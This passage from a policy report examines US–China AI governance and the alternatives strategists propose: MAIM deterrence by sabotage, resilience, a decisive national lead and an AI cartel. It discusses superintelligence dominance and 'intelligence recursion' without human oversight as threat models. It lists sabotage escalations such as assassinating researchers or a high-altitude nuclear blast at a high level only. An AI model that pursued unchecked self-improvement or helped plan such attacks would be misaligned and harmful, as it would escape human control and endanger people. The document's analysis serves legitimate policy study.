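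The looser version would probably change nothing for the United States, because Pentagon policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than an opponent. Under the stricter version, commanders would have to approve every target and would lose some of that speed. Neither side has shown any sign of accepting the stricter version. In September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones.

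### A patchwork

Political scientists call a set of overlapping bodies with nobody in charge a regime complex. In 2024, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted that AI would be governed by one rather than by a single world agency. Robert Keohane and David Victor had earlier argued that a regime complex suited climate change because governments could make progress where they agreed without waiting for a universal treaty.

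In 2024, Huw Roberts and three colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI. They identified two obstacles to international cooperation. Competition makes states unwilling to cooperate, and existing international bodies are gridlocked even on easier subjects. Because a new AI agency would face both obstacles, they recommended strengthening and coordinating the bodies that already exist.

Having many separate agreements also lets each power favour the forums where it is strongest. The United States prefers bilateral talks and voluntary agreements. China supports the UN, where most members are developing countries, and wants to host an organisation of its own. Chatham House describes the result as a deadlock over limits and inspections, and more meetings alone won't end it. Separate agreements can spread standards and knowledge among willing participants, but a limit on AI development would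 need both powers in the same agreement, and so far they have both joined only the least demanding ones.

### Cheap agreements or first steps?

A realist would say that the powers have signed only agreements that required no sacrifice, and would cite the New Delhi declaration and Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen rule. Fearon's theory also predicts that governments will make vague statements when they can't monitor one another. An institutionalist would reply that trust between rivals has to start with small promises, as it did with the hotline, and that the officials who meet now will know whom to call later. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the White House, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence.

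The existing military channels between the United States and China give some support to each view. A 1998 agreement brings their navies and air forces together to discuss dangerous encounters at sea. China cancelled those meetings in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The meetings resumed in 2024, including one in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that officials were also working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, though disagreements within the American government had slowed it. So the channels closed during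 the crises they were meant for, although the meetings later resumed.

The evidence to December 2026 fits the realist reading of what the two governments have done. Several events could change that.

| Later event | If the agreements are cheap | If they are first steps |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system from one country does serious harm in the other | No call, or a call after the news is public | A call before the other side has found the cause |
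| The trade truce expires or collapses | The AI talks stop with it | The AI talks continue |
| Companies' duty to report incidents | Neither government adds one for the channel's sake | Both require prompt reports |
| The Shenzhen understanding | It stays in interviews and general statements | A joint text defines which decisions need a person, and a weapons programme changes to comply |
| The Manchester Compact | Both powers sign general principles, or one stays out | Both accept a duty to disclose incidents and admit outside testers |

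An early call would be the strongest evidence, because the government making it would be admitting a failure it might have hidden. A signature on the Manchester Compact would be the weakest evidence, unless the text included something one of the powers had previously refused. New reporting laws would fall in between, since both countries may pass them for domestic reasons.

If nothing serious goes wrong, the incident channel will go unused, and outsiders won't be able to tell whether it works or was ever built. The two governments could easily settle that question by testing it regularly, as American and Soviet operators did with the original hotline, sending each other passages of literature every hour.

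## Could deterrence or one country's lead do what rules cannot?

The United States and China have jointly accepted only agreements that require little of them. Some strategists doubt that stronger ones will come in time and have proposed other ways to keep AI from upsetting the balance between the great powers. States could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, one country or coalition could build a lead large enough to set the rules, or the leading states and companies could form a cartel.

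### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a great power would sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence alone, and that because every government would know this, none would dare to try. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

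Sabotage could begin with hackers spoiling a training run. According to Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a government could then escalate by hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating researchers or firing missiles. At the extreme, it could set off a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics across the continental United States.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that MAIM could therefore work even if the victim never identified the saboteur.

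Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND objected that even a credible threat might not deter, because a government that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and sabotage would succeed 90% of the time. Racing is then worth 1 on average, so a government that gets nothing for halting will race. But if its rivals would tolerate a slower programme worth 3, it should give up the race whenever sabotage is more than 70% likely to succeed. Deterrence therefore works better if rivals share an understanding of which AI development is acceptable, which is itself an informal institution.

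Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection similarly. They want governments to tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, so that a determined rival has a reason to choose safer ones. Their main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

### Could a rival see the bid?

A government can't stop a project it doesn't know about. According to *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, governments would watch chips and data centres but could miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its technology, so it could raise tensions.

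Deterrence also depends on the speed of AI progress. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years. Delaney notes that the timing has to fall in a middle range, because a very fast advance would surprise China and a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

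False alarms are a danger even when progress is slow. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a bid for dominance. Intelligence agencies detect 80% of bids, but they raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. An alarm then has only about a 30% chance of being real. Under the assumptions used earlier to illustrate Patell and Guest's argument, a government should attack if it thinks domination is more than 20% likely. If a bid would certainly succeed, the government would therefore attack after every alarm, and about 70% of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

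Inspectors could change that decision. Suppose they visited after an alarm, recognised 90% of real bids and never mistook a harmless project for one. If they found nothing, the chance of a real bid would fall to about 4%, and the government would hold back.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that information matters this much. They say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". Their proposals include AI-assisted inspections of data centres, checks on where chips are, and talks to clarify red lines. In their view, critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring.

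### Could the rival stop it?

The argument that sabotage would work is that AI development is vulnerable. Frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that companies can't easily hide them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors at RAND, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this is enough. He argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread training across many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such defences take time and money, so a state that builds them falls behind in the race anyway.

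Sabotage may therefore be better at delaying a project than at ending it. Delaney counts the strategy as working if attacks delay American AI by at least six months, about the whole American lead over China. If China kept developing its own AI, Washington would see the sabotage as an attempt to win the race. Delaney expects this to provoke escalation, and thinks a settlement is more likely if China limits its own development too. That settlement would be a mutual cap, the kind of rule deterrence was supposed to replace.

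### Would the threat be believable?

Karl Mueller, writing in RAND's collection on the AGI race, explains that such threats are hard to believe because carrying them out often hurts the state that made them. Nuclear threats overcome this because even a small chance of catastrophe is frightening. Threats of hacking or minor sabotage are easier to believe, but those attacks also do less damage.

The threat also needs a trigger. Wildeford objects in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no red line as clear as a nuclear launch. A country could increase its computing power a little at a time and never give its rival an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying what would provoke it, and nobody has taken down the American power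 grid.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because governments already regard an attack on another country's grid as hostile, while training a model at home is legal and ordinary. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that governments don't yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect attitudes to change. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

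Mazarr's deeper objection is that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, which held because neither side could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides must stay able and ready to strike first, so each would watch the other for signs of an attack as well as a breakthrough.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose its power to an American superintelligence. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would resort to serious sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are his own judgements, but they illustrate how a strategy can be unlikely to succeed even when each step is more likely than not. He adds that such an arrangement would last only if each side could verify what the other was doing.

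A treaty could authorise the same attacks. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* cites MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The strikes would be no less dangerous, but members would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, so no single government would have to guess.

### Riding out the race

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and prepare to withstand whatever AI brings. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no country could gain total dominance at a single moment. Countries would therefore need better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and dispersed data centres more than the ability to strike. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) similarly argue for resilience over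 winning the race or restricting its pace in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Resilience needs less cooperation than any other strategy here, since a government can protect its own power grid without another country's agreement. But it could make later cooperation harder. Satellites miss many small data centres, so if a country dispersed its computing to survive an attack, a limit on compute would be harder to check. And if an advance did come suddenly, the promise not to attack that Mazarr proposes would be hardest to keep when it was most needed.

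### Leading first and making rules later

Another group of strategists wants one side to win the AI race and then use its position to make the world safer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead in superintelligence so that it could use part of that lead to make the technology safe. Dario Amodei proposed the same year that a coalition of democracies gain military superiority through AI and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. He has also written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI.

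By September 2026 Amodei wanted a voluntary slowdown, at least among American companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) dates his essay to 12 September and says he offered independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) says he also asked for cooperation between countries. Elon Musk endorsed the call, and Sam Altman agreed to admit auditors. Asked about a slowdown the next day, Trump said that America was ahead of China and should stay there.

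Amodei's two aims conflict because both rely on the same lead. A country that slows down for safety gives its rival time to catch up, so it can't slow down much if it also wants to use its lead to dictate terms. If the rival keeps its pace, the lead lasts L/(1−v) months, where L is the lead in months and v is the leader's new pace as a fraction of the rival's.

| Leader's pace compared with the rival's | Time until a 6.5-month lead is gone | Time until a 9-month lead is gone |
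|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 6.5 months | 9 months |
| Half | 13 months | 18 months |
| Three-quarters | 26 months | 36 months |

The lead might last longer than this if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. Even so, a slowdown of several years would need China's agreement. A slowdown among American companies would also need government help. Amodei argues that without at least a waiver from competition law, it could count as illegal collusion.

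The argument that a lead could last depends on AI progress speeding up. If AI capability doubles every year, a rival 6.5 months behind has about 69% of the leader's capability. If it doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the rival with about 11%. But the rival would still reach the leader's present level in 6.5 months, so the leader would have only that long to make its advantage permanent. Mazarr thinks many gains would take years, because companies have to test discoveries and manufacture products. Lawfare, an online magazine about national security law, argues that AI will spread even faster than earlier weapons technology, so a temporary lead will bring little reward.

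A longer lead would run into the commitment problem, because rivals would have to trust promises that the leader might later become strong enough to break. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Good intentions at a private company might not reassure rivals either. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers treated it as evidence of American state power.

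The post-war leaders Ikenberry describes had an easier task, because they offered restraint after the war had settled who was strongest. An AI leader would have to reassure its rivals during the contest. Hendrycks and colleagues' main argument against seeking a monopoly is that a rival that was not reassured would attack. The leader can restrict chips and models on its own, but to win safely it would need some of the institutions it had planned to set up afterwards.

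### A cartel of the leaders

In RAND's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of the leading states and companies. They think limiting AI itself is hopeless because inspections would expose too many secrets. The cartel would instead try to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might put a digital mark in every military AI system, run these systems on separate hardware and make the systems' decisions easier to audit. Countries outside the cartel would face stricter terms and have to adopt the same standards to get advanced military AI from members.

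Rockets are a historical example of weapons becoming easier to distinguish from similar technology. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they put missiles in hardened underground silos and kept launchers above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Governments made that choice for military reasons, but it also helped arms control.

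Vaynman and Volpe also explain why companies might join. Some would want the higher prices that certified products can fetch, such as wood from sustainably managed forests. Others would fear being shut out of markets. The American chemical industry, for example, faced losing up to $600 million a year if it were excluded from markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

A digital mark identifies only the systems whose owners chose to mark them. A military could cheat by leaving the mark off a system and calling it civilian, so inspectors would still have to examine civilian systems, which would again risk exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe expect the rules to make cheating harder over time, and point out that Iran found its nuclear work harder to hide after it accepted inspections.

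The cartel would also have less to withhold than nuclear suppliers do, because anyone can adapt a published model for military use. Vaynman and Volpe reject rule by one dominant state because, they argue, AI lacks choke points. Chips have more choke points than models do, so a supplier cartel would have more power over hardware than over models.

They say the cartel could work only if being first to AGI gave no state an overwhelming advantage, if blurring the line between civilian and military systems brought no large or lasting gain, and if membership exposed no valuable company secrets. The first condition contradicts the reasoning for both sabotage and seeking a decisive lead. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, the cartel's members would cheat to get it, but if it wouldn't, they would have less reason to threaten one another's data centres.

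### What each strategy still needs

| Strategy | What a state could do alone | What would need others' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Spy on a rival's projects and attack them | Which projects are acceptable, and how to check a suspicious one |
| Resilience | Protect infrastructure and disperse data centres | Promises not to attack |
| A lasting lead | Develop faster and restrict its own chips and models | Allied controls, and guarantees that rivals believe |
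| A cartel | Mark its own military systems | Common standards, audits and penalties |

A realist would answer that the right-hand column only reflects the balance of power. Each side would draw red lines where it could enforce them, and a dominant country or a cartel would write rules that suited itself. Choi found that institutions that mainly bind minor powers did best when one great power ran them, which partly supports this view. Hendrycks and Khoja also think states won't hurry to accept verification "without a strong cause", and that the threat of sabotage could provide one.

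Even so, inspectors in the false-alarm example prevent an attack without changing either side's weapons or aims. A government might let them in because it fears sabotage, but its rival would hold back because of what they found.

India's dealings with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that Vaynman and Volpe use as a model, show both effects. The club's rules shut India out of most civilian nuclear trade because it had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, after pressure from Washington, members exempted India even though it kept its nuclear weapons. But India had first agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones and open 14 reactors to international inspectors.
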